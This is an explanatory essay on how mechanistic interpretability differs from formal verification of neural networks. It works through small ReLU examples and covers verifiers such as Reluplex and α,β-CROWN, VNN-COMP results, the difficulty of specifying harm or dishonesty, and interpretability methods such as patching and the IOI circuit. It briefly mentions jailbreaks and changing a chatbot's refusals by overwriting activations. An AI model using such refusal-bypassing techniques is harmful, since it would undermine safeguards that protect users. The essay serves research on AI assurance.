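# Mechanistic interpretability, formal verification and ambitious interpretability: what each claims about a neural network

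## The question and the background it needs

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to explain a trained neural network's behaviour by finding the internal parts and computations that produce it. Some of them pursue ambitious mechanistic interpretability, which aims to understand networks completely. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system satisfies a specification on every input the specification covers. A specification states precisely which inputs are under consideration and what property the outputs must have. Engineers developed formal verification for software and hardware and later extended it to neural networks, whereas mechanistic interpretability has concerned neural networks from the start. Both fields are meant to give people reasons to trust a system that nobody wrote line by line, and people who work on AI safety disagree about where the boundary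 between them lies.

### An exchange from July 2023

On 8 July 2023, the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper published *Eight Strategies for Tackling the Hard Part of the Alignment Problem*, a post about ways to make AI systems do what people intend. He sorted the strategies by whether their users must know in advance what a failure would look like and how it would come about. The easy strategies require neither, the medium ones require one, and the hard ones require both. He listed ambitious mechanistic interpretability and formal verification separately in the hard group, and added that he would not be surprised if neither ever worked out.

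A commenter beneath the post asked whether the two might help each other. Formal verification, the commenter wrote, struggles with specification because people have to state a safety property as bounds on inputs and outputs, and many of the properties they care about are hard to state that way. An engineer can easily specify that a few pixels in an image may change by a small amount, but it is harder to define a dishonest answer in terms of the words a chatbot reads and produces. The commenter suggested stating properties in terms of features, the internal patterns that interpretability researchers discover, instead of raw inputs and outputs.

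Casper replied that he did not work on the subject, then asked whether this would "take the formal out of formal verification". If so, he was inclined to call it "a form of ambitious mechanistic interpretability". The commenter answered that the result would be formal provided researchers had interpreted the relevant parts of the network correctly, but conceded that it would not be formal in the strongest sense. For example, a proof might show that whenever feature A takes a certain value, feature B also takes a certain value. Someone would have to work out what A and B mean, but not the mechanism that connects them. The commenter also admitted having trouble finding concrete examples.

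The two disagreed about substance as well as the name. Casper grouped formal verification with the strategies that require knowing how a failure happens, while the commenter proposed a guarantee without that knowledge. Casper also did not use "ambitious" as a compliment. Two months earlier, on the interview podcast AXRP (2023), he had agreed that interpretability, as he saw it, was about finding and fixing bugs in models, particularly dangerous behaviour that appears only on very unusual inputs. Elsewhere on the forum, he listed papers that had reverse-engineered parts of networks, but cautioned that he did not expect such methods to scale beyond toy problems.

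Papers have since been published on the combination the commenter was trying to describe. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (February 2026) has "provable guarantees" in its subtitle. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (September 2026) takes what its subtitle calls a formal perspective and comes with formalizations in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. Because the label is in use, it matters what it covers.

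### What is inside a neural network

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers into another through a series of layers. The inputs may represent the brightness of pixels or pieces of text, and the outputs may represent the likelihood of each possible label or next word. In the simplest designs, each layer consists of neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, and passes on the total, or zero if the total is negative.

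A network small enough to work through by hand has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and two neurons:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

output = h₁ + h₂

The weights are the multipliers, which are 1 and −1 for the neuron h₁, −1 and 1 for the neuron h₂, and 1 and 1 for the output. The activations are the neurons' values for a particular input. With x₁ = 0.7 and x₂ = 0.2, the activation of h₁ is 0.5, that of h₂ is 0, and the output is 0.5. With x₁ = 0.1 and x₂ = 0.9, the activation of h₁ is 0, that of h₂ is 0.8, and the output is 0.8. Activations depend on the input, while the weights stay fixed once training has ended. During training, a computer runs the network on many examples and adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the errors. A large language model has billions of weights, and nobody chooses their individual values.

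We can see from the six weights above that this network computes the distance between its two inputs. One neuron handles the case in which x₁ is larger, the other handles the case in which x₂ is larger, and the output adds their values. This explanation is mechanistic because it identifies the parts and what each does, and it is complete because it accounts for the output on every input.

In larger networks, researchers usually describe the parts as features. A feature is a pattern in the activations that researchers take to represent something, such as a concept or a property of the input. It may correspond to a single neuron or involve several. In the small network, neither neuron alone encodes the signed difference between the inputs, x₁ − x₂, but subtracting h₂ from h₁ always gives it. Researchers call such a weighted combination of activations a direction, and many of the features they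 report in language models are directions.

Researchers have not settled how to find the right features. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual reason for turning to tools such as sparse autoencoders, which is that concepts need not line up with single neurons. A sparse autoencoder is an additional network that re-expresses a model's activations as a combination of a few items from a large learned dictionary. However, the paper reports that the ordinary neurons in certain layers of a language model give as sparse a set of features as the autoencoders do, so researchers can trace a behaviour through about as few neurons as dictionary items.

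The concept of a feature is also disputed. The forum post *Partly against discussion about generic "features" in mechanistic interpretability* calls it probably the field's most debated core concept. The post reports that people in the field, when asked for a definition, tend to describe features as the basic operations of the algorithm that the network implements. But the network may not implement a single clean algorithm. This matters for the proposal beneath Casper's post, because a property stated in terms of features can be no clearer than the features themselves.

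A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers say produces a particular behaviour. In the small network, h₁ with its incoming and outgoing weights is the circuit that produces the output when x₁ exceeds x₂. The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* discusses a well-known example from an image-recognition network, in which an early curve-detecting neuron feeds a later one through a five-by-five grid of weights. In language models the standard example is the induction head, a component that helps the model continue a repeated sequence. When the model has to predict what follows "ABABA", the induction head locates an earlier A and raises the likelihood of B, the letter that came after it.

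When researchers talk about reverse-engineering a network, they mean finding features and circuits of this kind. Chris Olah, one of the founders of the field, compares this to figuring out how a compiled computer program works from its binary code, which a machine can run but a person can hardly read. In his analogy, the weights correspond to the binary, the network's architecture to the machine that runs it, the activations to the program's memory as it runs, and a neuron or feature direction to a variable.

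The analogy between a trained network and a compiled program is helpful but limited. An analyst who takes a binary apart knows that there is something definite to recover, because a programmer wrote the source code with some purpose in mind. Training sets a network's weights by reducing its errors, without any source code, so an orderly algorithm may describe those weights exactly, roughly or hardly at all.

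Researchers have done all of this on small models. One case study in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) examines a transformer (the type of network behind current language models) that solves a logic puzzle known as 2-SAT. The puzzle is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables meets every either-or condition in a list. Each puzzle had ten conditions and only five variables, so a network could check all 32 possible assignments. The researchers interpreted the model's first block by studying its attention patterns, which show the parts of the input from which each position draws information. This was not enough for the second and last block, so they had a program learn decision trees that described what the block computes. Even though the model was tiny and they had interpreted both blocks, they presented evidence rather than proof that their interpretation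 met a list of conditions which, they argue, any valid interpretation should meet.

### Two questions that are easy to confuse

Casper's reply touches on whether explaining a mechanism is a way of verifying it, and on whether complete understanding and proof are the same goal. Someone could answer no to the first question and still think that complete understanding, if anyone achieved it, would make proof unnecessary.

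Verifying a property of the small network does not require explaining what the network computes. Suppose the specification is that the output never exceeds 1 when both inputs are between 0 and 1. The proof has two cases. If x₁ is at least as large as x₂, then h₂ is zero and the output is x₁ − x₂, which cannot be more than 1. If x₂ is larger, the same argument applies with the inputs exchanged. A computer program could find this proof by checking which neurons can be active together, without anyone noticing that the network computes a distance.

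A network can also be explained without being verified, because an explanation can be accurate enough for a researcher's purposes without ruling out an input that violates the specification. Suppose that training had left one weight slightly off, so that h₁ = max(0, 1.02x₁ − x₂). A researcher could still reasonably say that the network computes the distance between its inputs, since that description would never be wrong by more than 0.02. But at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 the output is now 1.02, so the specification is false.

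Explanations can still help someone who wants a proof. In the original network, each of the two neurons has an activation between 0 and 1, which is enough to prove that the output cannot exceed 2. Knowing that the two neurons are never active at once lowers that bound to 1. An explanation may therefore supply a step that a proof needs. Jason Gross's *Guarantees-Driven Mechanistic Interpretability* builds a research programme on this relation, using the size of a proof to measure how much mechanistic detail someone has understood. But an explanation becomes part of a proof only after someone has shown that it holds for all the inputs in question.

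Complete understanding of a network would include everything a proof could offer if that understanding were exact. Someone who knew exactly what a network does on every input could derive any true property of it. For the small network with its original weights, knowing that it computes the distance is enough to prove the bound of 1 in one line and to settle many other questions. But if completely understanding a large network means having a human-readable account that fits its behaviour closely, there will still be leftovers like the 0.02, and in a network with billions of weights many such leftovers can add up.

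The goals also differ in scope. A proof concerns one property that somebody chose and wrote down beforehand. A person who understands a network should be able to answer questions about it that nobody specified in advance, and perhaps notice dangerous behaviour that nobody was looking for. Casper's interest in bugs on very unusual inputs fits this broader goal.

### Why the label matters

If a regulator reads that a developer has verified a property of a system, she can conclude that no input covered by the specification violates that property. She does not have to ask how many inputs the developer tried, or whether an attacker might find one that the developer missed. If she reads instead that the developer has explained the system's behaviour, she cannot draw that conclusion. She learns something about how the system works from the explanation, but how far she can rely on it depends on how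 closely it fits the network and on which inputs the researchers used to check it. The same applies to a user deciding whether to hand over medical records or control of a machine.

The word "verified" also supports a narrower conclusion than it suggests. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* points out that a proof removes the gap between a specification and its implementation, but leaves open the gap between the specification and the world. An attacker can still exploit whatever the specification omits. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* counts verification as an important part of the safety portfolio and warns against claiming too much for it. If overclaiming is a concern even when the proofs are real, there is less justification for applying "verified" to results that depend on someone's interpretation of what a feature means.

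Interpretability researchers mostly do not claim to verify anything. The review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes progress that promises "greater assurance over AI system behavior". Assurance comes in degrees, and there is nothing wrong with offering some. The risk is that a qualified claim in a research paper can easily lose its qualification when someone repeats it in a safety report or compliance document.

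New discoveries about a network also affect proofs and explanations differently. A correct proof stays correct whatever anyone later discovers about the network, though people may decide that it addressed the wrong property. The Alignment Research Center describes what it calls heuristic explanations as open to revision whenever someone points out further structure, and informal versions of these explanations are already common in work on circuits. A regulator who has approved a system because its developer explained it would therefore need a way to learn of revisions.

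## What formal verification of a neural network requires

In the standard form of neural network verification, researchers take a network f, a condition P on its inputs and a condition Q that describes unacceptable outputs, and ask whether any input x satisfies both P(x) and Q(f(x)). Such an input is a counterexample, showing that the network violates the specification. If none exists, the network satisfies it.

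Q describes the failure that engineers want to rule out. For example, to prove that a collision-avoidance network never advises an aircraft to hold its course when another aircraft is directly ahead, engineers would use P to specify the distances, angles and speeds that count as "directly ahead" and Q to specify that the network advises holding course. A program called a verifier then looks for an input that meets both conditions. It reports "sat" (for satisfiable) if it finds one and "unsat" if it proves that none exists.

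Three requirements separate a formal verification result from other evidence about a network. P and Q must be precise enough for a computer to evaluate. The result must hold for every input that satisfies P, including untested ones. It must also rest on a proof, or on a computation that cannot wrongly report success, and other people must be able to check it. Testing can meet the first requirement but not the second. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes earlier certification work that tested a collision-avoidance system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Even that many tests cannot rule out a wrong answer from a neural network, because distances and speeds vary continuously and the network could fail between the tested points.

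### Sound and complete verifiers

A sound verifier never certifies a false property. A complete verifier decides every query it receives, given enough time and memory. A program that answered "unknown" to every query would be sound, since it would never certify anything, but useless. Practical incomplete verifiers leave some queries undecided but are typically still sound, as the chapter *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in NNV* notes. A verifier can be complete in this sense even if nobody completely understands the network.

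A tool can give useful answers without being sound. One example is SobolBox, which took part in the field's annual competition (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). SobolBox runs the network on sample points, searches near the most extreme outputs for more extreme ones, and reports "unsat" if the range of outputs it found contains no violation. Its developer calls these verdicts high-confidence but unsound, because the network's true range may be wider. A sound verifier has to err by overestimating the range.

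### A proof by bounds and cases

A smaller version of the network from the previous section shows how a sound verifier works. Let x stand for the difference between the two original inputs, so that x lies between −1 and 1. Write ReLU(z) for max(0, z), the operation that each neuron applies to its total. The network is

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

and the claim is that y ≤ 1. In the standard form, P is −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 and Q is y > 1.

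The simplest sound method is interval bound propagation, which computes lower and upper bounds on each neuron's activation, one layer at a time. Here it puts each activation in [0, 1], which gives the bound of 2 from the previous section. That bound is too weak to prove the claim, so a verifier that stopped here would have to return "unknown". The bound is weak because the method treats the two neurons separately. It allows the first neuron to have its activation at x = 1 while the second has its activation at x = −1, although no single input produces both.

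The earlier proof removed this slack by splitting the problem into two cases. In the present notation, y = x when x ≥ 0 and y = −x when x < 0, so y is at most 1 either way. Verifiers automate this argument with a method called branch and bound. The verifier first computes bounds for the whole region. If they don't settle the claim, it branches, usually by choosing a neuron and treating "active" and "inactive" as separate cases. It then computes bounds for each case and branches again wherever they are still too weak. It can stop once it has proved the claim in every case or found a counterexample in one.

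Better bounds reduce the need for branching. A verifier can bound a neuron's activation with two straight lines, one above and one below, instead of two numbers. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) never exceeds (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) never exceeds (1 − x)/2. When the verifier adds these bounds, x cancels and the sum is 1. This proves the claim without a split, because the lines preserve the dependence of both neurons on the same x. But the lines are only approximations. At x = 0 they allow y to be as large as 1, although its actual value is 0. In a network with many layers such errors build up, and the verifier still has to split.

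### Reluplex and α,β-CROWN

Reluplex (2017) was an early verifier for networks with ReLU neurons. Katz and colleagues based it on the simplex method, a standard algorithm for deciding whether a set of linear equations and inequalities has a solution. The ReLU operation is the only nonlinear part of such a network, so the network becomes linear once each neuron is fixed as active or inactive. Because n neurons can produce 2ⁿ combinations, Reluplex postpones fixing them for as long as it can. It gives each neuron two variables, one for its total input and one for its output, and allows them to violate the ReLU relationship temporarily while it searches.

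The worked example in the paper uses the same equations as the network above. The query is whether some x between 0 and 1 gives a y between 0.5 and 1. Reluplex starts with every variable at 0, which puts y below its permitted range, so it raises y to 0.5. To keep the equations true, it also raises the first neuron's outgoing activation to 0.5. That neuron's incoming total is still 0, which violates the ReLU relation, so Reluplex raises the total to 0.5 and then x to 0.5. The second neuron's incoming total becomes −0.5, so its activation of 0 is correct. All the conditions now hold, and Reluplex returns x = 0.5 as a solution without splitting any neuron into cases.

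Katz and colleagues applied Reluplex to 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Engineers were considering the networks as a replacement for a lookup table of more than two gigabytes. Each network had 300 ReLU neurons, five inputs (such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft) and five outputs, one for each possible advisory. Reluplex proved for 42 of the networks that the system never reports "clear of conflict" in specified situations with another aircraft directly ahead. For 41 networks, it also proved a property of the score given to "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is distant and much slower, but it ran out of time on the remaining four. Those 41 proofs took about four and a half days of computing and more than 1.5 million case splits.

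The program that produced these results used floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers, because exact arithmetic was too slow. Katz and colleagues monitored the rounding error and corrected for it, but acknowledged that this increased confidence in the results without guaranteeing soundness.

The leading verifier today, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with branch and bound and runs on graphics processors. The α is the slope of a lower line. When a neuron's total z can be negative or positive, any line αz with α between 0 and 1 never rises above ReLU(z), and the verifier adjusts the slopes to make the final bound as tight as possible. The β refers to a way of using the case splits. If a neuron is assumed to be active, its total cannot be negative, but earlier line-based methods could not make full use of that fact, and other verifiers handed each case to a slower general-purpose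 solver. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and Xu, 2021) built the assumption into the bounds through extra adjustable parameters and reported speeds up to a thousand times those of branch and bound with such solvers. A user can also stop the branching early and keep the bounds reached so far, which makes the method incomplete but still sound.

### What verifiers can handle now

The organizers of VNN-COMP run all the tools on hardware of equal cost. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The 2025 round had 8 teams and 16 sets of instances in its regular track (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). In 2026, 13 tools competed, and the regular track had 24 sets with 3,373 instances. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them (94%), proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample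 in 1,182.

The teams that propose the instances choose the networks, the properties and the time limits, and some deliberately remove easy cases, so that 94% does not estimate the chance that verification will succeed on an arbitrary network. The main advantage of the sophisticated tools is that they can more often prove that no counterexample exists. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entrant that tries a standard attack on the network and then computes bounds without branching, found 1,007 counterexamples, not far short of the winner's total, but only 544 proofs.

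The table gives a selection of the networks and properties in the competition, with figures from Ladner and colleagues.

| Task | Parameters | Inputs | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | Safety conditions hold in every state within fixed limits |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 30 | Every point in a box around a sentence gets the same class |
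| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | Advisories are appropriate in specified situations |
| Image classification by small transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | Small changes to the colour values do not alter the label |
| Image generation | 500,000–68 million | 5 | The image shows an obstacle at about the requested distance |
| Image classification by VGG16 | 138 million | 150,528 | Changes to one or more pixels do not alter the label |

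A large network's presence in the competition does not mean that any tool proved much about it, and the overall totals do not show whether one did. Parameter counts can also mislead. The image generators have up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs, so a verifier has to cover only a five-dimensional region. The transformers are closer in design to language models, but the team that proposed them cut them to two or three layers and replaced one standard component because transformers are so hard to verify. Even the larger of the two is more than ten thousand times smaller than a language model with a billion weights.

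The competition also shows that current practice falls far short of the requirement that other people can check the result. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but an "unsat" verdict usually comes with nothing to check, so users have to trust the verifier's code. The organizers recorded 94 wrong results or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one for α,β-CROWN. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 instances. Its developers created it in two months with Claude Code, a tool that has an AI model write software. The organizers list no wrong results for it, but few people would want to base a safety certificate on unchecked results from a program written this way.

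The remedy is for the verifier to output a proof that a separate program can check. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, and *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough for the checker. Research on such proofs is growing, but VNN-COMP does not yet require them, though its organizers describe doing so as a longer-term goal.

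### Why most properties cover only small regions

Katz and colleagues showed that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. This means that a proposed counterexample is quick to check, but no known method always finds one quickly when one exists, and most computer scientists believe no such method is possible. A verifier that tried every combination of active and inactive neurons in an ACAS Xu network, which has 300 neurons, would face about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases.

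One VNN-COMP benchmark, which consists of 3-SAT puzzles converted into networks, shows why verification is difficult. These puzzles are like the 2-SAT puzzles in the previous section, except that each condition has three alternatives, as in "a or b or not c". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a neuron that computes max(0, c − a − b) has activation 1 when this condition fails and 0 when it holds. With one such neuron for each condition, and some more to exclude inputs between 0 and 1, the network reaches a certain output only if the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was always fast on small networks would therefore always be fast on these puzzles, and no known method is.

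This result describes the worst case, and many networks are easier to verify. Katz and colleagues found that splitting about a tenth of the neurons in Reluplex was often enough for the bounds to determine whether each of the others was active. The difficulty also depends heavily on the size of the input region. If x in the small network ranges only from 0.4 to 0.6, the first neuron is always active and the second never is, so interval bounds give the exact range of y without any splitting. As the region grows, more neurons can switch between active and inactive, and the number of possible cases multiplies.

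How hard a network is to verify depends on how it computes its function as well as on the function itself. For the 2026 competition, Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen contributed a benchmark that rewrites a network so that it gives exactly the same outputs but has more neurons that can switch, which makes the same property harder to prove.

For these reasons, verification research has concentrated on local robustness. A network is locally robust at a given input if it assigns the same label to every input within a small distance. For images, the specification usually allows each colour value to change by a fixed amount, such as 2 steps on a scale of 255. The small region keeps the computation manageable. The specification is also easy to write, because the label comes from the dataset and nobody has to define what a cat looks like. Most existing benchmarks cover only small regions around data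 samples or part of the possible inputs, according to the paper that introduced the control-system benchmark in the table. The networks in that benchmark must satisfy their specification everywhere within fixed limits, but they have no more than six inputs.

Proving local robustness can take a lot of computation even at this scale. Konstantin Kaulen trained image classifiers with methods designed to make verification easier, then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network for up to 1,000 seconds each. One classifier labelled 83.5% of the unaltered photographs correctly, but the verifier could prove that the label stayed correct under changes of up to 2 steps for only 66% of them, and it ran out of time on 6.6%. A network trained for changes of up to 8 steps labelled 57% of the unaltered photographs correctly, and the verifier could prove robustness to those changes for 35%. Each proof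 covers only one photograph and its close variants, so it doesn't apply to new photographs that a user takes.

Some researchers would rather verify code extracted from a network than the network itself. The talk *Provably Safe AI* describes what its speaker calls a toy example, in which an automated system studied a network trained to add numbers and produced Python code for the algorithm the network had learned. The researchers then used Dafny, a language for writing verified programs, to prove that the algorithm adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training set. This guarantee is much broader than local robustness, but it applies only to the extracted code, so a developer who wanted to benefit from it would have to run the code in place of the network.

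### Writing the property down

A proof is only as useful as its specification, and specifications can be wrong even for simple systems. One ACAS Xu property required that "clear of conflict" never receive the worst score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex found violations in 35 networks. The researchers later decided that the behaviour was acceptable, because the networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advisory and may do so even when the other aircraft is far away. Reluplex had correctly found violations of a property that did not express what the engineers wanted.

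Those engineers could describe the situation with five measurements. Nobody has a comparable formula for dishonesty, the example raised in the comments on Casper's post. Q would have to distinguish a chatbot's deceptive replies from its honest ones, but whether "the shop closes at six" is deceptive depends on when the shop closes, how the chatbot represents the closing time, and what the user will take the reply to mean. The same reply to the same question can be honest one day and deceptive another, so no condition on the text alone can separate them.

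Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to specify formally that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm depends on many facts about the world, so a formal definition would need a very detailed model of it. The specification could instead forbid advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful, but a verifier would then need a reliable way to extract beliefs from the network. Harm is also a vague concept, and people disagree about borderline cases. A measurable substitute may track harm well in ordinary situations but stop doing so once a capable system optimizes for it. They add that a requirement never to lie raises the same difficulties.

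A language benchmark in VNN-COMP shows how much such a substitute can leave out. One of its two networks has to recognize when a user is asking whether they are talking to a robot. An existing language model converts each sentence and generated variations of it into lists of numbers, which are then reduced to 30 numbers each. The specification takes the smallest 30-dimensional box that contains all the resulting points and requires the network to put every point in the box in the same class. A proof of this is sound, but a new paraphrase may land outside the box, and the box may include points that correspond to no sentence. Even if the network recognizes the question every time, the chatbot may still give a false answer.

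Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that engineers write a specification for a whole system when they cannot write one for each of its parts. A self-driving car, for example, can have a rule about collisions even if nobody can define correct recognition of a pedestrian. They also suggest writing the specification as a logical formula in which trained networks supply the meaning of some terms. This makes the formula possible to write but leaves open whether those networks have learned the right concepts, and a similar question arises for specifications stated in terms of a model's internal features. They observe that most approaches to AI safety need some formal statement of what a system should do. This is a fair reply to the claim that another approach avoids the problem, but it does not provide the missing specification.

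### From the network to the world

Even with a good specification, a proof about a network covers only the relation between its inputs and outputs. Dalrymple and colleagues distinguish this from a guarantee about outcomes, such as whether anyone gets hurt. They call approaches that aim for a guarantee about outcomes "guaranteed safe AI". These approaches add a world model, a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. The verifier then has to show that the system meets its safety specification according to that model.

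Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that formal verification cannot deliver strong guarantees in the near term, because proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. He gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had used a formal verification tool to show that the onboard software would not fail from bugs in its own code, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed or that a transistor would not break. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of the risk.

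He expects the gap to be wider for the threats that worry AI safety researchers most. He thinks that proving a new virus could not harm people would require simulating its effects on a human body over several years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* makes the same objection, and its speaker estimates that such a proof would require a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

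Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. Suppose a proof shows that a system stays safe for n steps according to the model, and the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step. The real system then stays safe with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over 1,000 steps, this lower bound is 99.9% if ε is one in a million, but only 37% if ε is one in a thousand. The guarantee therefore depends heavily on ε, which has to come from observation and judgement.

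They also argue that a dangerous AI system would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, so if such a system is possible, sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible too. That may be true, but people might still be unable to inspect such a model or know when to trust it. They reply more convincingly that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world. Someone who trusts a system because it passed its tests is assuming that the tests resemble the conditions of use. With a world model, others can at least examine the assumptions, but the guarantee is conditional on the model.

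A commenter on Dickson's post objected that he had attacked an implausibly broad version of the proposal. Dalrymple and colleagues do list more modest goals, such as a DNA synthesizer that provably cannot produce certain pathogens. If engineers supply a list of forbidden sequences, the software's refusal to make them is a property of symbols, which is much easier to prove. But the proof would not cover a dangerous sequence missing from the list.

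## What a mechanistic explanation claims and how it is tested

A mechanistic explanation describes what a network's components compute and how those computations produce its behaviour. In the network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), for example, the first neuron passes on x when x is positive and the second passes on −x when x is negative, so the output is |x|. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) divides such an explanation into a "where", which is the circuit, and a "what", which is the algorithm the circuit carries out, together with a rule for reading the activations as values of the algorithm's variables.

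Someone who explains a network this way is making a claim about how it computes its outputs, as well as what those outputs are. A network could also produce |x| by squaring x and taking the square root. The explanation above would still predict every output of that network, but it would be wrong about how the network computes them. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) call agreement on outputs behavioural faithfulness. They call it explanatory faithfulness when the intermediate steps of an explanation also match the network's activations, layer by layer. They define this over a data distribution, meaning a range of inputs and how often each occurs, so an explanation can meet even this stricter standard and be wrong about inputs outside that distribution.

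Researchers can read every weight, but in a large network the weights don't show which parts matter for a given behaviour. To find out, researchers interfere with the network while it runs.

### Ablation and activation patching

In an ablation, researchers replace the activations of some components and see what the rest of the network does without them. If they set the second neuron in the network above to zero, the output is still 0.6 at x = 0.6, but at x = −0.4 it is 0 instead of 0.4. They can conclude that the network needs the second neuron for negative inputs.

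The result depends on the replacement value. Mean ablation replaces the second neuron's activation with its average over inputs between −1 and 1, which is 0.25. The network then outputs 0.85 at x = 0.6, so the neuron seems to matter for positive inputs as well. A third option, resampling ablation, uses the neuron's activation on another input chosen at random.

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) argues for resampling. When researchers say that a component doesn't matter, they usually mean that it carries no information relevant to the behaviour. Deleting such a component could still harm the network, since later parts may rely on its typical value. A resampled activation is unrelated to the current input but is still a value that the component produces, whereas a zero or an average may be a value that it never takes.

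Activation patching uses two inputs that differ in some informative way. Researchers run the network on one input and save the activations, then run it on the other and replace one component's activation with the saved value. For example, the first neuron's activation at x = −0.4 is 0. Patching it into a run at x = 0.6 lowers the output from 0.6 to 0, which shows that the first neuron was producing the output. Patching in the second neuron's activation instead raises the output to 1.0, which shows that the network adds the two neurons' activations. But no input makes both neurons active at once. Patching can reveal how parts combine, but it does so partly by putting the network into states like this one that it never reaches by itself.

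Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use a chatbot's refusals to show how much such an experiment supports. If overwriting the activations at some layer makes the chatbot refuse more often, researchers can claim that intervening there changes refusal under the conditions they tested, but not that they have found the refusal mechanism or that the effect will hold for new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past refusals).

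### The IOI circuit and what it left out

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) combines these tests to study a circuit in GPT-2 small, an early language model. It examines how the model completes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The answer is the indirect object, Mary, so the paper calls the task indirect object identification (IOI). A simple algorithm can solve it: find the names in the sentence, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

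They looked for this algorithm in the model's 144 attention heads, the components that move information from one position in the text to another. They measured the logit difference, which is Mary's logit minus John's. A logit is the score a model gives a possible next word before it converts the scores into probabilities. The difference averaged 3.56 over many sentences built from 15 templates, and the model gave the right name the higher score 99.3% of the time.

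Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output with a method they named path patching. For each head, they ran the model on an IOI sentence but replaced the head's direct input to the output with its value from a sentence containing three unrelated names. A large fall in the logit difference meant that the head contributed directly to the answer. They then used the same method to find heads that influenced those heads, and repeated the process back towards the input.

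They found three "name mover" heads that attend mainly to Mary and copy her name to the output. Four "S-inhibition" heads steer the name movers away from John, the subject of the second clause. The S-inhibition heads rely on heads that detect that John's name has appeared before, some of which are induction heads. To check that the name movers copy names, the researchers calculated what each would output if it attended entirely to a given name. That name was among the top five candidates more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

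The full circuit has 26 heads. To test it alone, Wang and colleagues mean-ablated all the other heads, taking the averages over sentences with three unrelated names. These averages keep the grammar of each template but lose the information about which name is repeated. The circuit's logit difference came within 0.46 of the whole model's, which they reported as 87% of the model's performance.

That figure does not show that the circuit is complete. Knocking out all three name movers at once reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads took over their function. The researchers added eight of these backup heads to the circuit, but the discovery raised the question of what else they had missed. A model might contain two identical circuits, either of which is enough to produce the answer, and a researcher who found only one would measure perfect faithfulness while missing half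 the mechanism.

They therefore tested for completeness by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model and checking whether the two still performed alike. The two did perform alike when the researchers removed heads at random or one class at a time. But when a search program chose heads to maximize the gap, the gap reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The researchers could not interpret most of the sets it found. They also tried a simpler circuit without the backup heads or the heads that push against the right answer. It came within 0.1 of the whole model, closer than the full circuit did, although the random tests easily showed that it was incomplete. So a circuit can score better on faithfulness by leaving out part of what the model does.

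The explanation also covers only attention heads. GPT-2 small has layers of neurons, called MLPs, between its attention layers, and the researchers left all of them running in every circuit experiment. When they knocked out every MLP after the first, the model could no longer do the task, so the 87% measures the 26 heads working together with MLPs that nobody had explained. The researchers also did not understand what determines where the S-inhibition heads attend. The logit difference compares only two names, so it misses cases in which the model ranks some other word above both. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small gave the right answer on 79.7% of its IOI prompts.

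Wang and colleagues used their explanation to look for sentences that would confuse the model. The circuit works by detecting a repeated name, so they inserted a sentence that repeats the other name. In one example, John and Mary go to the store, the inserted sentence says that Mary had a good day, and John then gives someone a bottle of milk. With such insertions, the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time. This counts in favour of the explanation, though the researchers admitted that someone could have found such sentences without it. They also said they did not fully understand how the model handles these inputs, so their account does not fully cover them.

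### Causal scrubbing

The IOI tests measure whether a set of heads is sufficient, but they don't directly test what each head is supposed to compute. Causal scrubbing tests both together. Its hypotheses consist of a graph of the network's computation, a simpler graph that serves as the interpretation, and a mapping from each part of the interpretation to a part of the network.

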